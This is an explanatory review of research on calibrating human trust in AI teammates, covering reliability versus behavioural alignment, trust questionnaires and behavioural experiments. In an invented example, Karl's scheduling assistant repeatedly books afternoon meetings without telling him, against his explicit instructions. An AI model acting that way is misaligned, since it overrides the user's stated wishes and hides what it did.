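# How an AI's Reliability and Its Fit with User Preferences Together Shape Trust in Human-AI Teams

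## What it means to trust an AI teammate the right amount

In human-AI teaming, people and artificial intelligence systems depend on one another to reach a shared objective. A clinician may work with a diagnostic model, a rescue crew with a search robot, or an office worker with an assistant that answers email. In each case the person has to decide how much to trust the AI, which depends on both how often it gets the task right and how closely it acts as that person wants and expects. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. Much of the theory of trust in machines grew out of research on autopilots and industrial control, where operators and designers could usually agree on what a good result was, so the difference between a correct action and a wanted one mattered little. That difference matters more when an AI writes letters in someone's name.

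Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, place AI systems on a range from static instruments to adaptive partners. A decision aid whose recommendation the person may take or ignore sits near the tool end. A system that adjusts its suggestions to what the person does, or makes decisions of its own, is closer to a teammate, though they add that the term "teammate" does not imply human-like agency. In practice, working with a teammate differs from using a tool because each side's next step depends on the other's, so the person has to anticipate the AI as well as check it. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, include anticipating a partner's behaviour among the requirements for coordinating with a robot.

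We also can't assume that people and their AI teammate share an objective. The US National Academies report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) points out that people may distrust an AI that performs well. The AI may act on more information than they can see, so that its goals differ from theirs.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Researchers on AI mostly take their definition of trust from one of two papers. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Importantly, the goals are those of the person doing the trusting. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), writing about people at work in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to action than an attitude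 is.

Reliance is the act of following the AI's advice, delegating a job to it, or leaving it unchecked. Trust encourages reliance but does not determine it. In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) give the example of a driver who says she trusts her navigation system to find the best way through rush hour, but stays on her usual road when it proposes a detour. On their account, she weighs what she expects from the system against what she expects from going without it. If her usual road nearly always gets her to work on time, she can trust the system, as she says, and still ignore the detour.

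People may also rely on a system they do not trust. A driver lost at night may follow a navigation system she thinks is poor because she has nothing better. Mayer and colleagues likewise note that coworkers may cooperate without trust when they lack alternatives. People can also trust a system without using it. Lee and See mention operators who intend to use automation they trust but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Researchers therefore cannot measure trust by recording whether people follow advice, or measure use with a questionnaire about trust. The literature often blurs this distinction. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025), for example, uses "trust" to mean observed reliance on an AI's opinions. Liking an assistant is also different from trusting it, since a user may find it pleasant and know that its guidance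 is poor.

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in an AI and the trust the AI merits. Overtrust is trust above that level, and undertrust is trust below it. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See call undertrust "distrust", but the National Academies committee suspects that distrust is a separate state, closer to active suspicion, as when an operator thinks someone has hacked the system. "Undertrust" is therefore the safer term for simply expecting too little of an AI.

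More trust is therefore not always better. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, argue that designers should aim for calibration, because a product built only to raise trust or acceptance may increase overreliance on a system that makes mistakes.

### What trust rests on

If trust should match what an AI merits, it helps to know how people judge merit. According to Mayer and colleagues, they consider ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a firm may trust an engineer with a technical analysis but not with an important customer. Benevolence is good will towards the person doing the trusting, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person doing the trusting finds acceptable. Someone who pursues profit at all costs is following a principle,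 but only people who accept that principle would see them as having integrity.

These grounds are related but can vary separately. Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee looking for a mentor. One candidate is a manager with exceptional ability and a deserved reputation for honesty, but no particular attachment to the employee. The employee might not confess a mistake to this manager, who might use the information in the way that helps the company most. A kind but inept mentor is no safer, and could do real harm to the employee's career by telling the wrong people the wrong things.

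Lee and See apply this to machines, matching ability to performance, integrity to process and benevolence to purpose. Performance is what the automation does and has done. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation and the operator's goals. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as intended. The last pairing is the weakest, as they recognise, because automation has no intentions of its own. It does carry its designers' intentions, however, and people readily attribute motives to a machine that talks.

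For present-day AI, Fike and colleagues interpret ability as competence, and interpret benevolence and integrity as fit with the user's goals or ethical standards and as perceived legitimacy. Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues (2023), in *A Quantum Model of Trust Calibration in Human–AI Interactions*, go further, arguing that users judge all these grounds for trust against their own wants. Even ability then depends on whether the AI does the job that this particular user wants done, which a test-set score may not measure.

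People also use what a system does to guess how it works and what it is for. Suppose a navigation system sends a driver down a closed road. Now suppose instead that it keeps routing her past an advertiser's petrol station, over open roads, adding one minute to her trip. The delay is trivial, but she now has reason to wonder whose interests the system serves. Both acts are trust violations, meaning they give a person reason to lower their trust. The closed road is a failure of performance, and the petrol station route is a breach of good will or principle. Lee and See, drawing on research about close relationships, expect trust based on an understanding of the agent's motives to be less fragile than trust based on reliable performance alone. If so, the damage from an act may depend as much on what the person thinks it reveals as on its immediate effects.

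### Reliability and behavioural alignment

Reliability is how often an AI performs its task correctly by a standard that does not depend on the user's preferences, such as whether a road was open or a scan showed a tumour. Behavioural alignment is how far the AI acts as this user wants and expects. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how an AI can satisfy any checkable standard and still get things wrong for its user. A digital assistant is handling an absent lecturer's mail when a student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The lecturer has always refused such requests for the sake of consistency, so the assistant politely refuses, citing the lecturer's rules. But the lecturer would have granted this one, because here care for the student outweighed the rule, and the assistant knew the facts and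 the precedents but not the priorities behind them.

"Alignment" covers several things that people tend to run together, and it pays to pull them apart.

- **Preference match** means that the AI weighs goals, such as safety against speed, as the user does.
- **Predictability** means that the user can foresee what the AI will do, whether or not they would have chosen it.
- **Agreement** means that the AI reaches the same answer as the user on a given case.

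An AI teammate can match a person's preferences, be predictable to her, or agree with her choices, and any one of these can be present without the others. For example, a driver may care more about safety than speed. Her navigation system also ranks routes by safety, but it uses reports of ice and roadworks that she doesn't receive. It matches her preferences even when it sends her along a road she could not have predicted and would not have chosen.

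She replaces it with a system that always takes the shortest road, however narrow. The system is predictable but doesn't fit her preferences, because she knows exactly which route it will propose this morning and would never choose it.

A third system picks the fastest route using live traffic data that she cannot see. Today that route happens to be the quiet road she had in mind, so she and the system agree by coincidence. The system isn't designed around her priorities, and she could not have predicted its choice. Tomorrow it may send her down the motorway. Agreement is easier to notice than shared priorities or predictability, but it is also easier to misread, because people can also mistake it for accuracy.

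Earlier theory divides these concepts somewhat differently. Lee and See list predictability alongside reliability, under performance, which makes sense for an operator watching a pump. But a system that fails at the same junction every day is predictable and unreliable. Predictability also is not enough to earn trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". Employees can predict this reaction, so they do not bring bad news. Hegemann and colleagues likewise note that an AI agent may consistently pursue outcomes that conflict with its user's values.

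Preference match also differs from benevolence, though the two look similar. An AI can weigh safety and speed exactly as its user does without anyone thinking it wishes the user well, and a devoted friend may drive more recklessly than the user would like.

### One hundred recommendations

An example shows why the distinction matters for calibration. Suppose an AI recommends 100 routes to a cautious driver and 90 are correct, meaning they are the fastest routes, as the AI reported. Of those 90, 20 go against her priorities because they follow icy lanes that she would gladly spend ten extra minutes to avoid. The 10 wrong recommendations don't help her either, so 90 − 20 = 70 of the 100 serve her.

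Suppose we measure her trust as the share of recommendations that she expects to help her. Trust matched to the system's accuracy would be 90%, and trust matched to its usefulness would be 70%. Imagine that she starts at 90%, having read the manufacturer's figures, and drops to 70% after a winter of icy lanes. Lee and See define trust in terms of help with the person's own goals, so by their standard her 70% is right and her original 90% was overtrust. Losing trust over unwanted behaviour can therefore be good calibration, even when the AI has made no additional mistakes. A researcher who grades the system against an answer key will instead record 20 points of undertrust and may try to restore her confidence. If she becomes so annoyed that her trust falls to 40%, she undertrusts the system by either standard.

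Whether she should follow the system's advice also depends on how good her own choices are. If the advice serves her well 70 times in 100, following it makes sense when her own choices would do so 60 times. It doesn't when they would do so 85 times, unless she can tell the good advice from the bad.

Often she can, at least roughly, and then a single figure leaves out useful information. Lee and See use "specificity" to mean how closely trust is tied to a particular function, or to a particular moment or situation. Suppose 25 of the 100 recommendations came on icy days, and all 25 were correct but included all 20 of the unwanted ones. Only 5 of those 25 served her, or 20%. On the other 75 days, the system made its 10 errors and served her 65 times, or about 87%. A driver who trusts it in dry weather and hardly at all on ice is better calibrated than one who trusts it at 70% all year, although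 both have the average right.

The count of 20 may be wrong. Given the National Academies committee's remark about wider information, a recommendation may look contrary to the user's priorities only because she cannot see what the AI sees. If 10 of the 20 disliked routes avoided something worse than ice, then 80 recommendations served her, and her drop to 70% was 10 points too large. The calculation also doesn't test whether her priorities are good, since a driver who likes to speed may accurately expect little help from a system that keeps to the speed limit.

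Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that calibrating trust assumes someone can tell which answers are correct and that the person's goals stay fixed. They describe a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. A decision tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The path is indeed shorter, but it has no trees, and the hiker gets soaked, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The recommendation's accuracy hardly helps anyone judge whether following it was a good decision, because path length was only one of the things at stake and the hiker might have done better to wait or turn back. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems but object to applying it to ill-defined ones.

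That seems right as a limit on the arithmetic, but not as a reason to drop it. In the example of the icy lanes, the driver can say which routes she did not want, so the 70% is meaningful. The figure is less reliable over time because, as Benk and Sokol note, an AI may change its user's preferences, which are the benchmark for judging it. After a few winters of fast routes, the driver may stop minding the lanes. The share of recommendations that serve her would then rise from 70% towards 90%, even though the system had not changed.

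## Trust questionnaires compared with what Army aviators did

In the example of the icy lanes, we could compare the driver's trust with the system's record because both were percentages. Researchers seldom have such directly comparable figures. They give people a questionnaire or record what people do with the machine, and either can easily be mistaken for a measure of trust. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) compared the two in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. At the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, they asked 17 active-duty aviators how much they trusted an automated system and logged how much the aviators used it.

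The aviators averaged about 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four trials of roughly five minutes in a simulator, monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources all at once. Automation was available for every task and was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. Aviators could switch it on unprompted, which Ranes and colleagues call delegation, or in response to an on-screen prompt that appeared when their performance dipped, which they call compliance. The researchers also recorded the share of time the automation was running.

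Before the trials, the aviators filled in a six-item questionnaire on how readily they trust automation in general. This measured trait trust, which belongs to the person and changes slowly. After each trial, they completed a 12-item checklist that measured state trust, meaning their trust in the automation they had just used. They also rated their workload on a slider while they worked.

Aviators with higher trait trust tended to report higher state trust. Each extra point on the general trust questionnaire was associated with 1.38 more points on the state trust checklist (p = .047, just under the usual .05 threshold). But neither questionnaire predicted what the aviators did. Every p-value was above .48 for the share of time the automation was running, and state trust didn't predict delegation (p = .990) or compliance (p = .386) either.

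Delegation depended much more on the task. With 17 aviators and four trials, each task came up 68 times. The aviators delegated resource management 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. Compliance with prompts was related to workload instead, with an average workload rating of 20.8 when aviators followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Task scores were 1.06 points higher for each additional 10% of time the automation was running. The automation did not make the work feel easier, perhaps because, as Ranes and colleagues suggest, the aviators kept watching it.

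More surprisingly, the aviators used the automation about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%. Ranes and colleagues think both levels may have seemed good enough to aviators with four tasks to do. The aviators may also not have noticed the difference. The simulator produced the lower setting by changing how quickly the automation responded and how far performance could drift, and these changes are harder to spot in five minutes than an outright mistake. Checklist scores for the two settings would help decide between these explanations, but the researchers do not report them.

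### What 17 people can and cannot show

A study of 17 people can detect a large effect but can easily miss a moderate one. With a sample this small, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to meet the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the true correlation between trust and use were 0.3, the study would detect it only about one time in five, and at 0.5 only about half the time. The four trials per person add some information about how each aviator's trust and behaviour changed, but they don't increase the number of aviators in the sample.

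The results are therefore good evidence against substituting the questionnaire for observed use, which would require a strong correlation, but weak evidence that trust has no influence on use. The link between trait and state trust is also uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 2.74 points. The difference between tasks is better supported, with 59 delegations out of 68 in one and 25 out of 68 in the other.

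The two kinds of measure also covered different things, because an aviator gave one set of checklist answers per trial but made separate decisions about four tasks. A single score can't explain why someone hands over tracking but keeps communications. Although trust requires having something to lose, a mistake in this simulator could not bring down an aircraft. The researchers did not vary whether the automation worked the way the aviators preferred, so the study concerns reliability alone.

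### The 12-item checklist

The checklist that the aviators completed after each trial is the most widely used trust questionnaire in research on people and AI. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues introduced it in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), and the journal version appeared in 2000. They wanted to start from how people use the word "trust", whereas earlier questionnaires had reflected their designers' theories of it.

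The researchers collected 138 words from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires. Seven graduate students in linguistics or English judged which words related to trust and wrote descriptions of trust, which supplied more words. Discarding irrelevant and ambiguous words left 96. Then 120 people from the university rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust, thinking of people, of automated systems or of trust in general. Another 30 people each compared all 435 pairs of the 30 strongest words. The researchers grouped the words by similarity and wrote one statement for each of 12 groups. Some groups were odd. For example, "The system is reliable" represents a group that includes reliability and honesty, but also friendship and love.

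During the checklist's development, no one used an automated system and then rated it. Jian and colleagues were open about this. They called the checklist a proposed scale and said it could be validated by letting a system get worse and seeing whether people both relied on it less and rated it lower. The aviator study came close to running that test 27 years later, and reliance did not fall. In *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction, expert reviewers judged that the checklist met 46% of their guidelines for developing a scale. They noted that its developers never defined trust, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the final statements rather than just the words they were based on.

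Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five statements are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am familiar with the system". To get a single score, researchers subtract each negative rating from 8, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then add or average all 12 ratings.

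Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found evidence that the survey's original form skews answers towards the positive, and counted at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. The order and wording of the items could both contribute. Respondents read about deception and injury before any favourable statement, which may affect their later answers. The negative statements are also strongly worded. Few people would call an autopilot underhanded, yet each denial raises the trust score. Someone who rates all five negative statements 1 (reverse-scored as 7) and the other seven statements 4 gets an average of (5 × 7 + 7 × 4) / 12 = 5.25. That looks like fairly high trust, but it mostly reflects the person's rejection of the negative statements.

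Researchers also disagree about whether to combine trust and distrust into a single total. Jian and colleagues treated them as opposites because words' ratings for trust correlated at about −0.95 with their ratings for distrust. But that correlation describes the meanings of words, and a person can have mixed feelings about a particular machine even when "loyalty" and "betray" are opposites in meaning.

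Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, tested the checklist on 1,485 US residents. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, with one performing well and the other failing. Trust and distrust scores were strongly but far from perfectly correlated (−0.70). A statistical model with separate trust and distrust scores fitted the answers better than a model with a single score, although it still missed the target on one of the researchers' three fit measures. The researchers advise against ever combining the items into a total. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, raises the same objection to reverse-scoring the distrust items and adding them to the trust items.

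However, splitting the checklist in two does not separate mistakes from bad intentions. The inaccurate chatbot in the video got basic facts wrong, such as the colour of the sky, but it was not being deceptive. Average distrust was still 4.81 among people who saw it, compared with 2.31 among those who saw the accurate chatbot, so a high distrust score may just mean that the AI is bad at its job.

### Short forms and general propensity to trust

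Twelve statements are too many to put to someone every few minutes, so McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, cut the checklist to three. These cover how confident the user is in the AI, how reliable it seems and how far the user can trust it. The researchers chose them on statistical grounds, and none of them is about integrity.

Two studies of 270 people each tested the full checklist by having participants read short descriptions of AI systems, including a self-driving car and a virtual assistant. In one study, the systems performed well or badly. In the other, they had high or low integrity, which roughly meant how fairly they operated and how well they followed the user's goals. Total scores fell sharply in both cases, by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations for poor performance and by 1.5 to 2.5 for poor integrity. In two smaller studies, with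 182 and 180 people, scores on the three-item version also fell in both cases. Either version can therefore help detect that something has damaged trust, but a low score does not show a designer which kind of problem to fix.

McGrath and colleagues are more in favour of using a single total score than Scharowski and colleagues are. They also found two groups of items, but they note that mixing positive and negative wording could have produced this split. In their first two studies, models that included the total explained over 70% of the variation in how far people intended to use the AI. These participants reported whether they intended to follow a system in a story, whereas the aviators had to decide whether to switch one on while tracking a target, so the two sets of results do not necessarily conflict. People also answered the questions about trust and intention one after the other, which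 probably strengthened the correlation. McGrath and colleagues call for tests against actual behaviour.

Propensity scales, like the one the aviators completed beforehand, measure how much a person tends to trust machines in general. A typical item is "My tendency to trust machines is high". McGrath and colleagues compared a scale of this kind with one about trusting other people. People with a higher propensity to trust machines usually trusted the particular AI more, although less consistently when it performed badly. Propensity to trust people was mostly not associated with trust in the AI, so researchers can't assume that someone who readily trusts people will also trust an AI.

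*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021), a review of how researchers measure trust, reports that the influence of propensity to trust also fades with experience. Measuring propensity is mainly useful as a baseline, because if one AI's users report more trust than another's, they may have been more trusting to begin with.

### Two respondents with the same total

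The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust is an attempt to record why someone trusts an agent as well as how much. Its 16 items are mostly single words, in four sets of four. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists them:

- **Reliable:** reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent.
- **Capable:** capable, skilled, competent, meticulous.
- **Sincere:** sincere, genuine, candid, authentic.
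- **Ethical:** ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity.

Ullman and Malle's (2019) *MDMT* combines the Reliable and Capable sets into a capacity trust score, and the Sincere and Ethical sets into a moral trust score. Respondents can decline to rate a word that does not fit the agent, which is useful when the agent is, for example, a thermostat.

Two invented respondents show what this adds. Rosa's scheduling assistant keeps getting time zones wrong, so she misses calls, but it asks what she wants, respects her answers and admits its mistakes. Karl's assistant never gets a time wrong, but it keeps booking meetings in the afternoon without telling him, even though he has told it three times to keep his afternoons free for his children. Suppose they answer the 12-item checklist as follows.

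| Checklist item | Rosa (inaccurate AI) | Karl (AI ignores his wishes) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 1 | 4 |
| Underhanded | 1 | 5 |
| Suspicious of it | 4 | 4 |
| Wary of it | 6 | 3 |
| Harmful outcome | 6 | 2 |
| Confident in it | 2 | 4 |
| Provides security | 4 | 3 |
| Has integrity | 6 | 1 |
| Dependable | 2 | 4 |
| Reliable | 2 | 5 |
| Can trust it | 3 | 2 |
| Familiar with it | 5 | 5 |

Rosa's five negative ratings add up to 18, which becomes 40 − 18 = 22 after reversal. Her seven positive ratings add up to 24, so her average is (22 + 24) / 12 = 3.83. Karl's ratings have the same sums, so his average is the same. Separate trust and distrust scores don't distinguish them either, because both respondents average 3.43 for trust and 3.6 for distrust. The three-item short form does distinguish them, with 2.33 for Rosa and 3.67 for Karl, but it misleadingly makes Karl's complaint look like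 a milder version of Rosa's.

Now suppose they fill in the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, rating each word from 0 to 7.

| Average rating | Rosa | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 2 | 5 |
| Capable | 2 | 6 |
| **Capacity trust** | **2.0** | **5.5** |
| Sincere | 6 | 2 |
| Ethical | 5 | 2 |
| **Moral trust** | **5.5** | **2.0** |
| All 16 items | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The overall averages are again identical, but the subscales show that the two assistants need different fixes. Rosa's needs to get better at time zones, while making Karl's more accurate would not help him.

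Real answers would be less clear-cut, since someone annoyed with an AI may rate it lower on everything. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle tested whether people distinguish the four dimensions. They gave 798 participants scenarios in which a robot's behaviour changed for better or worse on one dimension, and reported evidence that the components are distinguishable. A second version of the questionnaire, from 2023, divides moral trust into ethical, transparent and benevolent. According to the HRI Scale Database's entry on that version (2024), much of the information about its development is in Ullman's doctoral dissertation.

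Even the subscales don't exactly match this report's distinction between reliability and behavioural alignment. "Predictable" counts towards capacity trust, so an accurate AI that surprises its user can score lower there. More importantly, none of the 16 items is about whether the AI shares the user's priorities. If Karl's assistant openly ranked client meetings above family time, he might find it candid, principled and very competent, and still not want it to manage his calendar. The questionnaire registers ignored wishes only if the user sees ignoring them as a moral failing, so a separate measure of value alignment, like the one by Hegemann and colleagues, is useful.

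Newer scales for AI-generated text are also becoming more specific about what the user trusts. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* covers a user's willingness to follow a particular piece of advice, while older questionnaires cover the system in general. Rating particular advice suits a chatbot that may be sound on hay fever and poor on drug interactions. The scale keeps trust and distrust separate, and its developers report excellent statistical reliability, meaning that the items give consistent scores. But like the two-part checklist, separate trust and distrust scores would not by themselves distinguish Rosa's complaint from Karl's.

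### What behaviour measures besides trust

Given these problems, watching what people do may seem better than asking them questions. Kohn and colleagues describe nine behavioural measures, four of which matter most here.

- **Compliance** means following the AI's recommendation or responding to its alarm. Some researchers count only cases where the person had first chosen something else, because otherwise compliance looks the same as agreement.
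- **Delegation** means handing over a task that the person could have done.
- **Verification** means checking the AI's work before acting on it.
- **Intervention** means taking control back.

All four are forms of reliance or its opposite, and all depend on other things besides trust, such as workload. The aviators complied more when they were busy, and a busy person also has less time to verify or intervene. Someone with too little to do may check everything out of boredom. A researcher who sees high compliance and low verification may therefore mistake the effects of overwork for trust.

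Kohn and colleagues cite evidence that people become more self-reliant when risk is high, so they may delegate less and check more without thinking any worse of the AI. Behaviour also depends on how burdensome checking is, and some experimenters add a penalty, such as a 30-second delay, for each check.

People who trust automation equally can behave in opposite ways because their self-confidence differs. Suppose two pilots both expect the automation to stay on target 80% of the time. One expects to manage 90% herself and takes over, while the other expects to manage 60% and leaves it running. An observer would conclude that the second pilot trusts the automation more. Some researchers therefore ask about both trust and self-confidence, on the theory that people hand over control when their trust in the automation exceeds their confidence in themselves.

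Behaviour and questionnaires do sometimes agree. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with about 160 people who supervised four drones and could inspect each image before accepting the automation's identification of a target. In one version all four drones were always right, and in another, one drone was right only 70% of the time. People who received information about the drones' accuracy checked the faulty one most and rated it least trustworthy. They also checked the three perfect drones more, and trusted them less, than people whose drones were all perfect. Among people without that information, neither checking nor trust ratings differed significantly with reliability. This result makes it more plausible that the aviators, too, failed to notice the difference between 70% and 90%. Because the findings are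 group averages, they do not show that the individuals who reported the least trust did the most checking.

The same paper describes participants who questioned a GPT-based agent about moral problems. They rated it as highly trustworthy but had little intention of relying on it in future, the reverse of a driver who uses a navigation system she distrusts. They felt that the agent could not justify its judgements.

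A better test would measure trust, reliance and the machine's ability in the same units while holding other influences steady. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) propose such a test in *Quantifying Calibration* but have not yet published results. Players sort shapes on a conveyor belt and can hand any share of the work, from 0% to 100%, to a robot called Otto, which can handle 20%, 50% or 80% of the shapes in time. The game first adjusts the belt's speed until each player can sort 80% alone, so that differences in skill are not mistaken for differences in trust. After every 20 shapes, players report their trust in Otto and in themselves. If a player rates her trust in Otto at 50% and in herself at 80%, those ratings explain why she keeps most of the work. Her delegation alone would suggest that she did not trust Otto.

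## When the same number of errors does different damage to trust

Suppose Otto, the conveyor-belt robot, fails on one shape in five. It may fail only on the awkward shapes or only on the simplest ones, and its mistakes may be random or follow a pattern the player can learn. Otto is 80% reliable in every case, but the player may not trust it equally. Several experiments test this by keeping the number of errors fixed and varying the kind. They all involve failures of performance, because errors of principle or good will may damage trust differently.

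### Errors on easy tasks

An AI system may summarise a long document well and then miscount the letters in a word. Researchers call this unevenness a "jagged frontier", because the tasks an AI fails at are not always the ones people find hard. An error on an easy task might reduce trust more than an error on a hard one, since it makes the AI harder to predict. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 577 US adults, using a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions.

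Each participant watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, which ranged from three boxes in a line to seven boxes with a fork. It failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures fell on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then saw a summary of the results and bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents. For each new diagram, the computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Because people paid the random price rather than their own bid, their best strategy was to bid what they thought an attempt was worth. The bids therefore measure reliance with real money at stake.

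More errors reduced the bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. But people who had seen errors on easy tasks bid only slightly less than people who had seen errors on hard ones (23 cents against 25), and the difference was not significant (p = .161). Based on the rounded figures, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −1 to 3 cents. That rules out the 5-cent effect the study was designed to detect, but not a smaller one, and two extra errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents.

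Errors on easy tasks changed participants' expectations of AI's performance significantly more than errors on hard tasks did (p = .036). Participants rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" before and after the task. This is weak evidence because the test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about .07. The statements were also about AI in general. Still, a mistake on an easy task may lower someone's opinion of AI without changing what they will pay to use a particular tool.

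The bids also fell less than we might expect as errors increased. If the tool kept succeeding as often as it had in the demonstration, an attempt was worth 45 cents after one error, 35 after three and 25 after five. That value fell by 20 cents, but the bids fell by only 6. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted their own ability as well. But if they thought their instructions would work 60% of the time, the values would be 27, 21 and 15 cents, and that 12-cent fall is still larger than the fall in the bids.

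Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) found that errors on easy tasks undermine trust. In two experiments, people searched for targets with the help of an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. The second included false alarms as well as misses, and compared an aid that erred only on difficult trials with one that erred on easy ones too.

The two teams may have gotten different results because bids and trust are different things, which would fit the shift in expectations. However, the target-search experiments covered dependence on the aid as well as trust, so this is unlikely to be the full explanation.

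Another possible explanation is that people in a target search do the task themselves. Someone who can plainly see a target that the aid missed has direct evidence of being better than the aid. The people bidding on diagrams had only watched the tool work, and an "easy" diagram was one with fewer boxes.

The diagram experiment also made the pattern of errors easy to spot, because the tasks ran in rough order of difficulty and the failures clustered at one end. Anyone who noticed this could bid low for simple diagrams and high for complex ones, or the reverse. The average bid might then be the same in both groups even though people had paid close attention to where the tool failed.

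Finally, people may have become used to AI making silly mistakes. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors bid less than those who had seen five hard ones. Participants who read or watched things about AI more often showed no such difference. If familiarity matters, the people in the 2006 experiments may have been more like the participants who rarely or never followed AI. But Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, and only in the five-error condition. With fewer than 100 people in each of the six conditions, the subgroup was small, so another experiment would have to confirm the result.

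Their own explanation is that reliance depends on whether the AI's pattern of errors matches what the user expected and how clearly the user can see that pattern. A calculator's mix of abilities is very unlike a human's, but people know exactly what it can do and rely on it without hesitation. The researchers predict that errors with no visible pattern would reduce reliance more than errors with a surprising but obvious one. They haven't yet tested this, but other researchers have compared consistent errors with random ones.

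### Errors that follow a pattern

In *Impact of Agent Reliability and Predictability on Trust* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2020), 30 people, mostly postgraduate students, played a game in which they defended cities from falling missiles. A software agent aimed the gun, while the player fired it and could take over aiming at any time. *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021) describes the same participants and main results, so the two papers count as one experiment.

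In simulations without a player, two of the agents hit about 70% of the missiles and two hit about 30%. All four had some random scatter in their aim. One agent in each pair also had a constant offset, such as always aiming above and to the right of the target. This made its errors more predictable without changing how many missiles it hit in the simulations. A fifth agent aimed perfectly. Players rated their trust from 1 to 11 after each 90-second round.

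| Agent | Trust | Missiles destroyed | Seconds the player spent aiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% reliable, consistent errors | 7.82 | 82% | 5.3 |
| 70% reliable, random errors | 6.28 | 72% | 10.6 |
| 30% reliable, consistent errors | 2.16 | 60% | 24.2 |
| 30% reliable, random errors | 2.17 | 58% | 27.7 |
| Perfect | 10.61 | 98% | 1.0 |
| No agent | – | 64% | 25.1 |

Consistent errors raised trust by about 1.5 points when the agent was 70% reliable, but not at all when it was 30% reliable. Players did worse with either of the 30% agents than alone. The 30% agents' aim was so scattered that knowing which way they tended to miss probably helped little.

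But players may have trusted the consistent agent more because they did better with it, rather than because they valued predictability for its own sake. The two 70% agents were equally reliable alone, but players destroyed 82% of the missiles with the consistent one and only 72% with the random one, presumably because they could correct for a consistent bias. Their extra trust was well placed, since the consistent agent did help them more.

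The trust ratings also matched behaviour much better than the Army aviators' did, correlating at −0.80 with the time players spent aiming for themselves. But these agents' reliability ranged from 30% to 100%, while the aviators had to notice the difference between 70% and 90%.

To separate predictability from performance, we would need a flaw that people can foresee but can't correct for. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) comes closer to this, because knowing that its robot will freeze again doesn't let anyone prevent it. Each of 54 people solved six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot, which failed during the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip a piece. It failed in the same way each time for 18 people and in three different ways for the other 36.

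Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 after the first, faultless puzzle to 5.69 after the first failure. After the second failure, it rose a little among people who had seen the same failure twice and fell a little further among people who had seen two different ones. According to the abstract, trust fell less when the failures were alike, but the difference in trust was not significant (p = .36). People rated the robot as less intelligent after two different failures than after two of the same kind, but that difference had disappeared by the third failure.

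These results fit the idea that predictability increases trust mainly when people can use it. They are far from proving it, because only six people saw each type of failure repeated, and a study that small could easily miss a real effect.

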